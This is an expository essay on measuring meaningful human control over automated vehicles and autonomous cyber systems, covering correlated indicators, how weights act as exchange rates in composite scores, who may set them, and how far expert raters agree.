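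All 19 drivers whose answers were reported on responsibility said they had to stay in control and answer for the car. The researchers dropped any answer given by fewer than five drivers, so a few could have disagreed. Answers on the other criteria varied. Thirty-nine drivers said they kept both hands on the wheel, 13 said one, and 16 said it depended on which system they were using. The most common answer about alertness (26 drivers) and readiness to correct the car (28) was also that it depended on the system.

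Drivers accepted responsibility whether or not they did what it required. Some rested a hand on the wheel with just enough weight to trigger the sensor, or jiggled the wheel when a reminder appeared. A log of steering-wheel force would have recorded them as attentive. A single tracing score would have to combine acceptance of responsibility, a criterion that nearly everybody seems to meet, with others that many people meet only some of the time. If the score were an average, accepting responsibility would make up for not paying attention.

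Suryana and colleagues' comparison of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta bears most directly on whether indicators move together. They conclude that drivers' readiness to take over fell as their confidence rose. Drivers trusted Autopilot on the motorway, where they described relaxing, looking at the scenery and being less ready to take over. They thought Full Self-Driving Beta was riskier, particularly in cities, and described themselves as always ready, or even "hyper aware".

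Suppose an evaluator scores Autopilot on a motorway 4 out of 5 for tracking and 2 for the driver's readiness, and scores Full Self-Driving Beta in a city 2 and 4. These scores are invented but follow the pattern in the interviews. Both systems average 3. If Tesla then made Full Self-Driving Beta as dependable as Autopilot, and its drivers became as relaxed as Autopilot's, its average would still be 3. But the danger would have changed from frequent errors that an alert driver catches to rare errors that nobody catches.

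Some drivers didn't fit the pattern and said that automation made them *more* attentive, because they no longer had to make small steering corrections and could look further down the road or check their mirrors. The evidence for the pattern is indirect. The study rated tracking for each safety feature but didn't give a total for either system, so the claim that Autopilot tracked better rests on how much drivers trusted it. Drivers also used the two systems on different roads, and a motorway may relax people whatever the software does. The interviewers had not set out to study meaningful human control, the participants came from Tesla groups on social media, and no second coder checked how the researchers sorted the answers.

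Still, the pattern has a plausible mechanism, since a car that rarely makes mistakes gives its driver few reasons to watch it. One of the propositions accompanying Suryana's dissertation is that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they constantly see the situation as potentially dangerous. Some drivers in the simulator also said that dangerous moments and distrust of the new system made them feel more responsible, while a lack of safety made them feel less understood by the car. But in the Tesla interviews, drivers on Autopilot still accepted responsibility after they had stopped paying full attention, so danger may matter more for vigilance than for feeling responsible.

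If better tracking does make drivers less vigilant, one condition can fall as the other rises. An improvement to the car can then lower the driver's score, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a software update increased human control has to measure the driver again as well as the car.

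## How should the indicators be weighted?

An evaluator who has scored both the car and its driver and wants a single total has to decide how much each score counts. Munda and Nardo argue that a weight in a weighted sum is a rate of exchange between the scores, not a measure of importance, although it seems natural to give the more important condition the larger weight.

### What a weight does

Suppose an evaluator thinks tracing matters more than tracking, so she gives tracing a weight of 0.6 and tracking a weight of 0.4. She could compute either of these totals:

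- weighted sum: 0.4 × tracking + 0.6 × tracing
- weighted geometric mean: tracking^0.4 × tracing^0.6

Under the weighted sum, a car that loses one point of tracing needs 1.5 more points of tracking (0.6 / 0.4) to recover its total. This rate is the same everywhere on the scale, so even the loss of the last point of tracing can be offset by 1.5 points of tracking. The evaluator wanted to protect tracing, but the higher weight only increases the amount of tracking needed to make up for its loss.

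Under the geometric mean, the weights are exponents, and they set the trade-off between tracking and tracing in percentages. A gain of about 1.5 per cent in tracking offsets a loss of 1 per cent in tracing. For a car that scores 3 on both conditions, that is a rate of 1.5 points of tracking for each point of tracing, but for a car that scores 5 for tracking and 1 for tracing, the rate is 7.5 points.

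A plain minimum has no weights. An evaluator could multiply each score by a weight before taking the lowest, but a smaller weight would then give a score more influence on the result. If she halved all the tracing scores, for example, tracing would be the lowest score more often.

*Weighting methods*, a set of training slides by Kovacic from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists importance and trade-off as the two meanings of a weight. People who choose weights usually mean importance, and people who read the total usually assume that too.

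### Stated weights and actual influence

Equal weights don't guarantee that two indicators have an equal effect on a ranking. Here are invented scores for four cars:

| Car | Tracking | Tracing | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

With equal weights, tracing almost entirely determines the total, because the cars differ by four points on tracing and by only one on tracking. An indicator's influence can be measured by its squared correlation with the total, which is 0.94 for tracing and 0.06 for tracking.

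The evaluator can equalise the influence by weighting each indicator in inverse proportion to its spread, which here means 0.8 for tracking and 0.2 for tracing. Both squared correlations are then 0.5. But B now ties with C, although C has full marks for tracing and B has a 1, because with these weights one point of tracking counts as much as four points of tracing. The evaluator would also have to change this rate whenever the set of cars changed. If a carmaker released a fifth car that ignored cyclists, tracking would vary more and would need a smaller weight, although nobody had changed their mind about what tracing is worth.

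*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) illustrates the same problem with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If publications vary much more than the other two, they can account for about 78 per cent of the differences in the total, while teaching and administration account for less than 2 per cent each.

Indicators with the same spread can still have unequal influence on the total if some of them correlate. Suppose that teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and neither correlates with publications. The squared correlation with the total is then 0.66 for teaching and for administration, but only 0.23 for publications. An evaluator of human control might add one tracking score to two tracing scores, one for understanding the system and one for understanding responsibility. She would get the same figures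 if the two tracing scores had a correlation of 0.7 and neither correlated with the tracking score.

Paruolo and his co-authors measure an indicator's influence in real indices by estimating how much less the total would vary, on average, if everybody had the same score on that indicator. This statistic, the correlation ratio, also works when the relationship between the indicator and the total is not a straight line. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ranged from 11 to 33 per cent, but all four indicators had roughly the same influence because they correlated strongly. In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had the same weight, but one had several times the influence of the other because some components correlated negatively.

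Changing the weights may not give each indicator its intended influence. In *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) searched for weights that would do this. One of their examples was the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries manage their oil, gas and minerals. The index gives reporting practices a weight of 0.4 and three other components 0.2 each, but reporting practices had only 0.303 of the total influence. To raise this to 0.4, the search gave reporting practices a weight of 1.30 and safeguards a weight of −0.46, which would let a country raise its score by weakening its safeguards. When the researchers allowed only positive weights, nearly all the weight went to reporting practices.

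They had more success with a European index of how well land retains water. Its five indicators had equal weights, but the most influential affected the index about three times as much as the least. The indicators were only weakly correlated, so weights between 0.10 and 0.29 were enough to make their influence equal.

Low influence isn't always a fault, though. If every car on the market scored 5 for tracking, tracking would have no influence on the ranking, but it would still be necessary for meaningful human control. Influence also depends on comparing many cases, so it doesn't help an engineer working on one car. Becker and colleagues recommend the optimised weights as a learning tool and warn against applying them blindly, which seems right for human control. The measure can show that a ranking mostly reflects one condition, but it can't determine how much of one condition people should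 accept in place of the other.

### Ways of choosing weights

*Equal weights* are the most common default. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for the governance of AI agents with physical bodies, gives each of its four groups of measures a weight of 0.25. It presents this choice as neutral between dimensions, but acknowledges that nobody has calibrated its 22 weights against evidence. Equal weighting is still a judgement that a point in one group is worth exactly as much as a point in any other.

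Giving every indicator the same weight also gives more weight to properties that have more indicators. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance* weights 166 indicators equally, and 57 of them are about the environment, so the environment gets 34 per cent of the total weight. In the Delft simulator experiment, three of the five statements about control concerned whether the driver and the car understood each other, so a plain average would give that property 60 per cent of the weight. An evaluator can avoid this by averaging the statements for each property first, then averaging the results.

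The same assessment defends equal weights on the ground that the Sustainable Development Goals are indivisible. A similar argument for tracking and tracing, that neither condition ranks above the other because both are necessary, would not support equal weights. If a condition is necessary, no score on the other can make up for its absence, whereas equal weights let a point gained on one offset a point lost on the other.

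In *expert allocation*, specialists set the weights, for example by each distributing 100 tokens among the indicators. *When Not to Automate* (2026) scores jobs on four risks of automating them, using weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.15 agreed by experts at a research lab of the bank Santander. The weights matter only for jobs that have passed a separate gate on each risk, and only when a job's scores differ, since a job that scores 0.65 on all four risks gets 0.65 overall whatever the weights are.

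This method assumes that experts have the right kind of expertise. An engineer can estimate how often a car will fail to detect a cyclist, but that doesn't qualify her to decide how much responsibility people should give up for a car that fails less often. The question about tokens also leads experts to think about importance, while the formula uses their answers as exchange rates between indicators. It would be better to ask them how many points of tracking they would need to gain to accept losing one point of tracing, and whether the answer is the same at the bottom of the scale.

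*Pairwise comparison* breaks the task into smaller judgements. An expert might say that understanding the system matters twice as much as understanding responsibility, and that understanding responsibility matters twice as much as the driver's feeling of control. The weights are then 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If she also says that understanding the system matters only three times as much as the feeling of control, her answers are inconsistent, because the first two imply four times, and she should reconsider them. The best-worst method needs fewer comparisons, because she compares every indicator only with the most and the least important.

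Weighting is difficult when experts disagree. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a method for scoring language models used in finance, describes combining experts' comparisons by taking their geometric mean. If one expert thinks tracing matters four times as much as tracking and another thinks the reverse, the geometric mean of 4 and 1/4 is 1, so the two get equal weights, which neither expert believes is right. Averaging makes sense when experts make random errors in estimating the same quantity, but these two have a moral disagreement.

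*Statistical weights* come from the scores themselves. Principal component analysis finds the combination of indicators that varies most across the cases. Entropy weighting gives more weight to an indicator whose scores are more spread out over the scale. Both methods favour indicators that differ between cases, which is a strange basis for weighting a moral condition. If every car on the market scored 0 for tracing, tracing would get no weight, and the index would ignore a condition that every car failed.

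Paruolo and his co-authors note that weights from principal component analysis don't reflect the values behind an index and are hard to explain. They add that the Product Market Regulation Index dropped the method for a simpler one. *The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion* proposes a compromise in which experts set a minimum and maximum for each weight, and a formula chooses the weights within those limits that best separate the cases. For human control, the minimum would at least keep tracing from dropping out of the score.

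Another statistical method estimates the weights from people's past decisions. An evaluator could collect accident cases in which investigators decided whether somebody could fairly be held responsible for what the car did, then use regression to estimate how much each indicator contributed to their decisions. *CM-LRS* calls this kind of method the most rigorous of the five it lists. But the method assumes that the past decisions were right. If investigators tended to blame drivers who had no real ability to control their cars, the weights would reproduce that error.

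*Weights most favourable to each case* avoid the need to agree on one set of weights. Data envelopment analysis, which *Weight Constrained DEA Measurement of the Quality of Life in Spanish Municipalities* applies to 393 towns, gives each case the weights that make it score best relative to the others. A town with good schools and poor transport can put more weight on schools. This is fair when reasonable people have different priorities and each case may have chosen to excel at something different.

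Choosing the weights most favourable to each car is a poor way to treat a necessary condition. In a simplified version where the weights must add up to 1, a car that scores 5 for tracking and 1 for tracing would get a total of 5, because all the weight would go to tracking. If each condition needed a weight of at least 0.3, the car would still get 3.8. If an evaluator instead used the weights least favourable to each car, all the weight would go to its lowest score, so the total would be that score. With the same lower limit of 0.3, the car would get 2.2. A cautious evaluator could report 2.2 to 3.8 as the range of totals that reasonable people might give the car.

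### A weighted score for human control

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) computes a weighted score for meaningful human control and tests how much it depends on the weights. The paper considers software that chooses its own targets and actions once a state has authorised it. It scores eleven documented operations that governments or security companies have attributed to states, and one imagined defensive system that complies with strong controls.

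The score is a weighted sum of five dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1. The table lists the weights, the standard for full marks, the highest score any documented operation received, the score of the imagined system, and the level assumed in the threshold when the most civilian-looking target has an 85 per cent chance of being civilian.

| Dimension | Weight | Full marks if | Highest documented | Imagined system | Required |
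|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | The state has analysed the system's behaviour in all conditions of use | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Predict | 0.25 | The state can list the possible targets in advance | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Override | 0.30 | A named operator can stop it at any time | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Time | 0.10 | Hours pass before a visible action becomes irreversible | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
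| Audit | 0.10 | An outside body can review a log of every action | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.875 |

One operation happens to have the highest documented score on all five dimensions.

The threshold comes from two rules of the law of war. Under the rule of proportionality, the military advantage of an attack must be large enough compared with the expected harm to civilians. Nayak and colleagues set the smallest acceptable ratio, *R*, at 15 and translate it into a required score of 1 − 1/R for Override. For the rule of distinction between military and civilian targets, they require a score on the other dimensions equal to π, the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian. With *w* as the weight of Override, the threshold is the total of a system that just meets every requirement:

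threshold = (1 − w) × π + w × (1 − 1/R)

With the chosen values, it is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.933 = 0.875. If the target is certainly civilian, the threshold rises to 0.98 and even the imagined system fails. It passes only when π is at most 0.90. No court has adopted a ratio of 15, and Nayak and colleagues present the threshold as a design proposal.

The imagined system scores higher than every documented operation whatever the weights are, because it scores at least 0.85 on every dimension and no documented operation scores above 0.70 on any. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest scores that go into it. The order would hold even if the documented scores were 0.05 too low and the imagined system's scores 0.05 too high, since 0.75 is still less than 0.80.

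The documented operations also fail the threshold under any weights, because the threshold uses the same weights as the score and each operation is below the requirement on all five dimensions. Raising the weight of Override from 0.15 to 0.45 raises the threshold only from 0.86 to 0.89. Increasing *R* from 5 to 50 raises it from 0.835 to 0.889. Leaving out any single dimension doesn't change which systems pass.

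The order of the documented operations depends on the weights, although Nayak and colleagues write that the case ordering does not. Triton and WannaCry, two operations from 2017, score 0.21 and 0.20. WannaCry scores higher on Override and Time, and Triton higher on Understand and Predict. With equal weights, they tie at 0.216. WannaCry moves ahead if Override's weight rises above about 0.36 and the other weights shrink in proportion, which is well within the range Nayak and colleagues tested. Readers can therefore trust the gap between the two groups, but not the ranking within the documented group.

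Errors in the scores matter more than errors in the weights. Because the weights add up to 1, raising every score by some amount raises the total by the same amount. A uniform scoring error can therefore change a result only if it is at least as large as the result's distance from the threshold. The best documented operation is 0.215 below the threshold, so it would pass only if raters had underrated it by at least that much on every dimension. The imagined system is only 0.035 above, so it would fail if raters had overrated it by slightly more than that on every dimension. When Nayak and colleagues had three separate instances of a language model score the cases, all three gave the imagined system between 0.80 and 0.82.

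They gave the lower score wherever public reports did not cover a dimension. Lower scores make it easier to conclude that no operation passes, so this rule favours their negative finding, although they say it works against it. The finding still looks safe. If secret records showed that the state behind the best documented operation could have stopped it at any time, had hours to do so and logged everything for outside review, its total would rise from 0.66 to 0.84, which is still below the 0.875 needed to pass.

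The weights are less well supported as a measure of what matters. Nayak and colleagues gave Override the most weight because the EU's AI Act and the International Committee of the Red Cross both emphasise being able to stop a system. They say that no published study supports these numbers, and they propose a panel of 8 to 15 experts that they haven't yet convened. They treat Understand and Predict as tracking and Audit as tracing, so tracing gets a weight of 0.10. But under the 2018 theory, a person's understanding of the system belongs to tracing. Moving Understand there would raise tracing's weight to 0.35, even though the weight of each indicator stayed the same.

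The weighted score also lets high scores on some dimensions make up for weak control on another. Nayak and colleagues write that no dimension "can be traded away for a higher total", since lowering a score never raises the total, but this is true only if the other scores stay the same. If the imagined system's Override fell from 0.95 to 0.80 while Understand and Predict rose to 1, its total would rise from 0.91 to 0.925, although Override would now be below its requirement. They acknowledge a similar case, in which a system with full marks on everything except a 0.60 for Override passes with a total of 0.88. They therefore require evaluators to check each dimension separately as well. Any system that passes those checks will also reach the weighted threshold, so the separate checks determine the result.

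### A car that weighs safety against time

Weights can also sit inside the machine. Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, wrote the equations for the simulated car that learns to overtake a cyclist. The car tries to respond to two human reasons, not causing an accident or making people feel unsafe, and completing the journey quickly. Each gets a score that can reach about 1:

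- *safety* rises with the gap between the car and the cyclist and with the gap between the car and the centre of the road, and falls with speed
- *timeliness* falls the longer the car takes to pass, and when it departs from the speed the driver wants

The equations combine them as follows:

- control = tracking + tracing
- tracking = safety + timeliness
- tracing = knowledge × capacity
- the car overtakes when 2 × knowledge × capacity × safety > timeliness

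Knowledge grows with each encounter. Capacity falls when the cyclist swerves into the path of the passing car, which Calvert and Mecacci record as a bad experience. While the car waits behind the cyclist, timeliness drops until the inequality holds and the car pulls out. The car chooses its distance from the cyclist to maximize tracking, and leaves a slightly larger gap after bad experiences. Over 200 simulated encounters, bad experiences became rarer and the total for control rose.

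Adding safety to timeliness is one of several steps that introduce a trade-off, because a gain of 0.1 in one makes up for a loss of 0.1 in the other. If the car's safety fell from 0.9 to 0.6 and its timeliness rose from 0.3 to 0.7, its tracking score would rise from 1.2 to 1.3. By this measure, the car would be under more human control when it gave the cyclist less room.

Tracing also affects the decision. At the first encounter, knowledge is 0.4, so with full capacity the car overtakes only if safety is more than 1.25 times timeliness. As knowledge and capacity approach 1, safety only has to exceed half of timeliness. If timeliness is 0.6, the car needs a safety score above 0.75 at first, but only a little over 0.3 later. This is partly reasonable, since an experienced driver can manage in a tighter space, but it also means that better tracing can justify a less safe manoeuvre. Calvert and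 Mecacci say that the 2 in the inequality only balances the quantities and has no physical meaning, but it affects how much risk the cyclist bears.

Calvert and Mecacci add tracking and tracing with equal weights, a choice they call arbitrary and say has no evidence for or against it. The weights aren't quite equal in effect, because tracking can reach about 2 and tracing only 1. They multiply knowledge by capacity, reasoning that neither helps a driver who lacks the other. The same argument would support multiplying tracking by tracing, since each is necessary for meaningful human control. The case was meant to demonstrate the approach, and they invite others to propose better formulas.

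*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) describes a later controller for the same situation, with separate scores for the driver, the cyclist and the policymaker. One version of the car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds, and its scores for respecting human reasons fell over time. A version that could replan its route overtook the cyclist and took 18 seconds. The close pass lowered its scores for a while, and the policymaker's score fell further because the car broke the rule about keeping to the right-hand lane. A designer who wants to know which version is under more human control still has to decide how much the policymaker's loss counts against the 17 seconds the driver saved.

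### Who may set the weights?

*Drivers* have a claim to set the weights because the car acts for them and they can override it. Several experts in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) expected that the driver would take over and pass the cyclist if the car didn't. One thought drivers would find it "stupid" for the car to stay behind when the opposite lane was empty, and only one expert said outright that the car should stay behind the cyclist. If the car gives too little weight to the driver's time, she may overtake manually, perhaps less carefully. But a driver who sets the weights saves herself time by increasing the cyclist's risk. Although designers must allow for her impatience, it does not give her a right to decide how much risk the cyclist takes.

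Carmakers set the weights in practice, since they write the software. They know what the car can do and can test how it behaves under different weights, but they also profit from a high score. Given a little freedom, a carmaker whose cars have good tracking and weak tracing could choose weights that hide the weakness and defend them as the judgement of its own experts. Lonkar recommends that evaluators publish the weights before the evaluation and test how the result changes under plausible alternatives. Publishing the weights first would stop carmakers from choosing them after seeing the scores, but carmakers could still design cars to suit them.

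Regulators can apply the same weights to every carmaker and answer to the public for them. The law already forbids some trade-offs, since no amount of saved time makes a dangerous pass legal. However, regulators may give more weight to a reason they can enforce, such as keeping to the lane, than to one they can't measure, such as a cyclist's discomfort at having a car close behind her. One set of weights also doesn't fit every system. Nayak and colleagues point out that some systems for defending computer networks work only because they act faster than a person could stop them. These systems score poorly when Override has a high weight, but giving them different weights would invite every maker to ask for an exception.

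*People at risk* are harmed by a bad choice and usually have no part in making it. The cyclist didn't buy the car or agree to its terms. There are precedents for asking the people concerned. The OECD's Better Life Index lets members of the public rate the parts of a good life, and *Developing the multi-dimensional mobility divide index (MDI)* rejected equal weights for public transport because they might not represent the users' point of view. Cyclists might refuse any exchange between their safety and a driver's time, though, and that answer would have to be a gate because no weight could express it.

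People at risk may disagree even among themselves about how much weight to give tracing. A cyclist on the road benefits most from a car that responds to her, whoever is responsible for it. If a car kills her, her family will want somebody to answer for it. Data can't settle which weights are right, because neither view depends on a factual mistake.

The indicators may not need exact weights. Suppose tracking has weight *w* and tracing has weight 1 − *w*. A car that scores 5 for tracking and 1 for tracing gets a total of 1 + 4*w*, while a car that scores 3 on both gets 3 at any weight. The first car ranks higher if *w* is above 0.5, and the second if it is below. People who think tracing matters even slightly more than tracking can therefore agree on the ranking without agreeing on a number. Shin tested an index of national capacity in a similar way, under 27 alternative rules, and found that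 the results were stable. If the ranking of cars changes within the range of weights that drivers, regulators and people at risk would accept, the evaluator has found a moral disagreement that choosing one set of weights would hide.

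## How far do expert raters agree on graded assessments?

Evaluators who have settled on weights can still disagree about the scores. If one rater gives a driver 2 out of 5 for understanding her car and another gives her 4, the combined score may depend more on who did the rating than on whether the evaluator averaged the indicators or took the lowest. Statisticians have several ways to measure agreement between raters, and the results can differ widely for the same ratings.

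### Statistics for agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same answer. It can flatter them, because two raters who say yes to almost everything will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often the raters would match if each kept their own proportion of yes and no answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

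Suppose two raters judge whether each of 20 drivers accepts responsibility for her car. The first two rows below show invented answers in which the raters disagree on two drivers, each saying yes to one of them. The last row shows real answers from the Delft simulator experiment.

| Cases | Both yes | Only one yes | Both no | Agreement | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed drivers | 9 | 2 | 9 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
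| Mostly responsible drivers | 18 | 2 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| Simulator experiment | 38 | 19 | 0 | 67% | −0.20 | 0.54 |

The raters agree on 18 of 20 drivers in both invented sets. In the set where most drivers are responsible, each rater says yes 19 times, so they would agree by chance 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5 per cent of the time. They actually agree 90 per cent of the time, so kappa is just below zero.

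Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula but estimates expected agreement as 2 × *q* × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of yes answers. Here that is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5 per cent, so AC1 is 0.89. The reasoning is that raters only guess on hard cases, and a set where nearly all the answers match probably contains few hard cases. Kappa is instead based on the assumption that a high share of yes answers reflects the raters' habits. The answers alone can't show which assumption is right. The problem is realistic for human control, since all the Tesla drivers whose answers on this point Suryana and colleagues reported accepted responsibility. Evaluators can avoid it by including some cases where the answer should clearly be no.

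Graded scores need a measure of agreement that treats a 2 and a 3 as closer than a 2 and a 5. Suppose rater A gives four cars 1, 2, 3 and 4 for tracing, and rater B gives the same cars 2, 3, 4 and 5. They never agree exactly, so percentage agreement is 0 and plain kappa is −0.23. Both figures seem too low for raters who put the cars in the same order.

*Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses. Its usual version compares the average squared gap between the raters' scores with the average if their scores were paired at random. Here the two averages are 1 and 3.5, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71.

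The *intraclass correlation* estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between the cars. One version ignores a constant gap between raters and gives 1 for A and B, while the other counts the gap and gives 0.77. An evaluator who only wants to rank the cars can use the first version. But the gap matters if a car needs at least a 3 to pass, because A then fails two of the four cars and B fails only one.

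*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and the evaluator can choose how to measure the distance between scores. With squared distances it gives 0.71 for A and B. Alpha can also use only the order of the scores, which suits a tracing scale whose steps may be unequal.

The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the rated cars differ. If the raters' errors have a variance of 0.25 and the cars' true scores have a variance of 1, the correlation is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. If the same raters, with the same error variance, score more similar cars whose true scores have a variance of 0.25, it drops to 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. A high correlation from a varied set of cars therefore doesn't show that the raters can tell similar cars apart.

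### What researchers have reported for human control

Evidence on agreement between raters is missing for the evaluation cascade. Santoni de Sio and colleagues give no measure of agreement for their example car, and the five experts whom Verhagen and colleagues consulted discussed the adapted cascade but did not use it to score the same operator. These studies therefore don't show whether a second rater would also have given the example car a 2.

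The closest figures come from George and colleagues, who had two people code what the simulator drivers wrote after the experiment. One coder first listed every topic the drivers mentioned, such as low steering resistance or abrupt takeovers. The second coder reviewed the list, and then both independently judged whether each topic was present in the answers. Of 57 items, both marked 38 as present, one coder alone marked 9, and the other alone marked 10. These counts give the 67 per cent agreement, kappa of −0.20 and AC1 of 0.54 in the table.

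George and colleagues attribute the negative kappa to the lack of any item that both coders marked as absent, and they consider AC1 more robust. There were probably no such items because the list was drawn from the drivers' answers, so it was unlikely to include topics that neither coder would find there. If so, the study can't show whether the coders would agree that something is missing, and AC1 doesn't solve that. Two-thirds of the factors that at least one coder found were found by both. The coders then settled their differences through discussion and merged overlapping factors, leaving 47.

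Coding themes is easier than grading control. The two coders had to decide whether a sentence mentioned a theme such as steering resistance, and they still disagreed on a third of the items. A rater using the cascade must first decide what counts as evidence that a driver understands her car, then how much evidence is needed for a 2 or a 3. The coders' figures can't predict how closely cascade raters would agree, but they give no reason to expect close agreement.

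The Tesla interviews have no agreement figure because there was no second coder. Suryana and colleagues recommend using one in later studies. A program found the relevant passages by searching for pairs of keywords within 20 words of each other, so it would find the same passages every time. The researchers then judged whether each safety feature had worked as Tesla described, and coders could disagree about that. One driver said that his car stayed in the left lane when it became a turning lane and drove straight on. Suryana and colleagues write that the lane feature was still functioning as intended, because it kept the car in its lane, yet they classify the feature as not having worked as described. A second coder could reasonably have chosen the other category.

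Raters can also agree closely with one another and still differ from somebody else. Three instances of a language model gave Nayak and colleagues' imagined cyber defence system nearly the same scores, but all three put it below the threshold it had passed on the researchers' own scores. Their agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement among three independent raters would be, because instances of one model are likely to share its mistakes.

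### What happened when engineers rated hazards

Carmakers have long asked experts for graded judgements about safety. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, experts rate each hazardous event on three scales: *severity* (how badly it could hurt people), *exposure* (how often the car is in a situation where a failure would be dangerous) and *controllability* (how likely the driver or others at risk are to avoid the harm). A table converts the three ratings into one safety level, from QM (no special requirements) through A, B and C to D (the strictest). Controllability is the closest of the three to meaningful human control, but it covers only people who can act at the time, not designers or regulators.

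Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, tested how far experts agree on these ratings and whether written rules help. Twelve people with experience of such assessments, including eight specialists who had taken part in committee discussions on the standard, worked in three groups of four. They rated two failures of a driverless pod, one in which it drives into a pedestrian or cyclist and one in which it brakes when it shouldn't. The pod had a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button, and no steering wheel or pedals.

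Each group had to reach a consensus in each of four 25-minute rounds. After the second round, Khastgir and colleagues handed out rules for rating severity and controllability. For example, a pod that hits a pedestrian at 11 to 16 km/h gets a severity of S2 if the pedestrian is moving at 2 to 6 km/h. The groups changed members after the first and third rounds but kept their moderators. The table shows the safety levels they reached.

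| Round | Rules | Pod hits pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

Without rules, experienced specialists disagreed by up to three levels on the same event. At first, the rules did not improve the results. All three groups agreed on the braking failure in the last round, but this is weak evidence for the rules, because by then the groups had discussed it four times under the same moderators. Agreement on it had also improved between rounds 1 and 2, before anybody saw the rules. No comparison group did four rounds without the rules.

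The separate ratings were less encouraging. For the collision, all three groups had agreed on the highest severity, S3, in round 2. With the rules, two groups moved to S2 and one stayed at S3. Controllability ratings varied more with the rules than without them for both failures. Khastgir and colleagues gave no rules for exposure because they and another set of experts were almost certain that everybody would choose the top rating. Their agreement was a poor guide to the groups' ratings for the collision, which differed more on exposure than on severity or controllability.

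All three groups finally gave the braking failure an A, but one still rated its severity higher than the others did. The standard's table gives an A to an event with S1 for severity, the top exposure rating and C2 for controllability, and also to one with S2, the same exposure and C1. Two groups can therefore disagree about how badly people would be hurt and how easily they could avoid it, yet reach the same level because the disagreements cancel out. The same could happen with a combined score for human control if one rater thought a car had good tracking and weak tracing and another thought the opposite. Evaluators who report agreement only on the total would miss such disagreements.

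The groups' explanations suggest why the rules helped so little. Khastgir and colleagues had shortened the rules for the workshop and left out details such as the type of collision, so the experts filled in their own assumptions. Two groups said the rules made the process more objective, though they wanted more context and examples. The third said the rules were open to interpretation. One group also thought that experts from different cultures judged severity and exposure differently. This is plausible, since the workshop included both North Americans and Europeans, but the study didn't test it.

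Three groups and two events are too few for a reliable agreement statistic, and Khastgir and colleagues report none. Their design may also understate disagreement, because a group's consensus hides differences among its four members. As the first round showed, groups can discuss the same case equally carefully and still reach different answers.

Even if rules make experts agree, their ratings may be wrong. In the workshop's rule set, a pod moving at less than 11 km/h with an obstacle more than 6 metres away is rated harder to control when a collision is more than two seconds away than when it is one to two seconds away. That looks backwards, but the participants had instructions not to question the rules, so experts who followed them perfectly would have agreed on this rating. Khastgir and colleagues say their study didn't focus on whether the rules were valid.

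### How rating error changes the total

Suppose that a car's true score is 3 on every aspect, and that a rater is equally likely to give it 2, 3 or 4 on each. The average of two scores will be right in the long run, because high and low errors cancel out. The lower of the two scores will be too low in the long run, because it is often the one where the rater was too harsh. It will be 2 in five cases out of nine and will average 2.56. With four aspects, the minimum will be 2 in 80 per cent of cases and will average 2.21.

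The size of this effect is easy to work out for two scores with the same true value and independent errors that follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*:

1. The lower of two scores equals their average minus half the gap between them.
2. The average is right in the long run, so the whole shortfall comes from the gap.
3. The gap has a standard deviation of 1.41*σ* and an average size of 1.13*σ*.
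4. The minimum is therefore too low by half of that on average, or 0.56*σ*.

The table gives the figures for more indicators, in units of *σ*. The last column is for a car whose true scores are all 1*σ* above their gates, so it should pass.

| Indicators | Standard deviation of the mean | Average shortfall of the minimum | Chance of passing every gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 84% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 71% |
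| 4 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.54 | 18% |

Adding indicators makes their mean more accurate but biases their minimum further downward. If raters have a standard error of 0.7 points, which would be good on a six-point scale, a car whose true score is 3 on each of four aspects will get about 2.3 on average under the minimum rule. A car scored on ten indicators will therefore tend to get a lower minimum than an equally good car scored on two.

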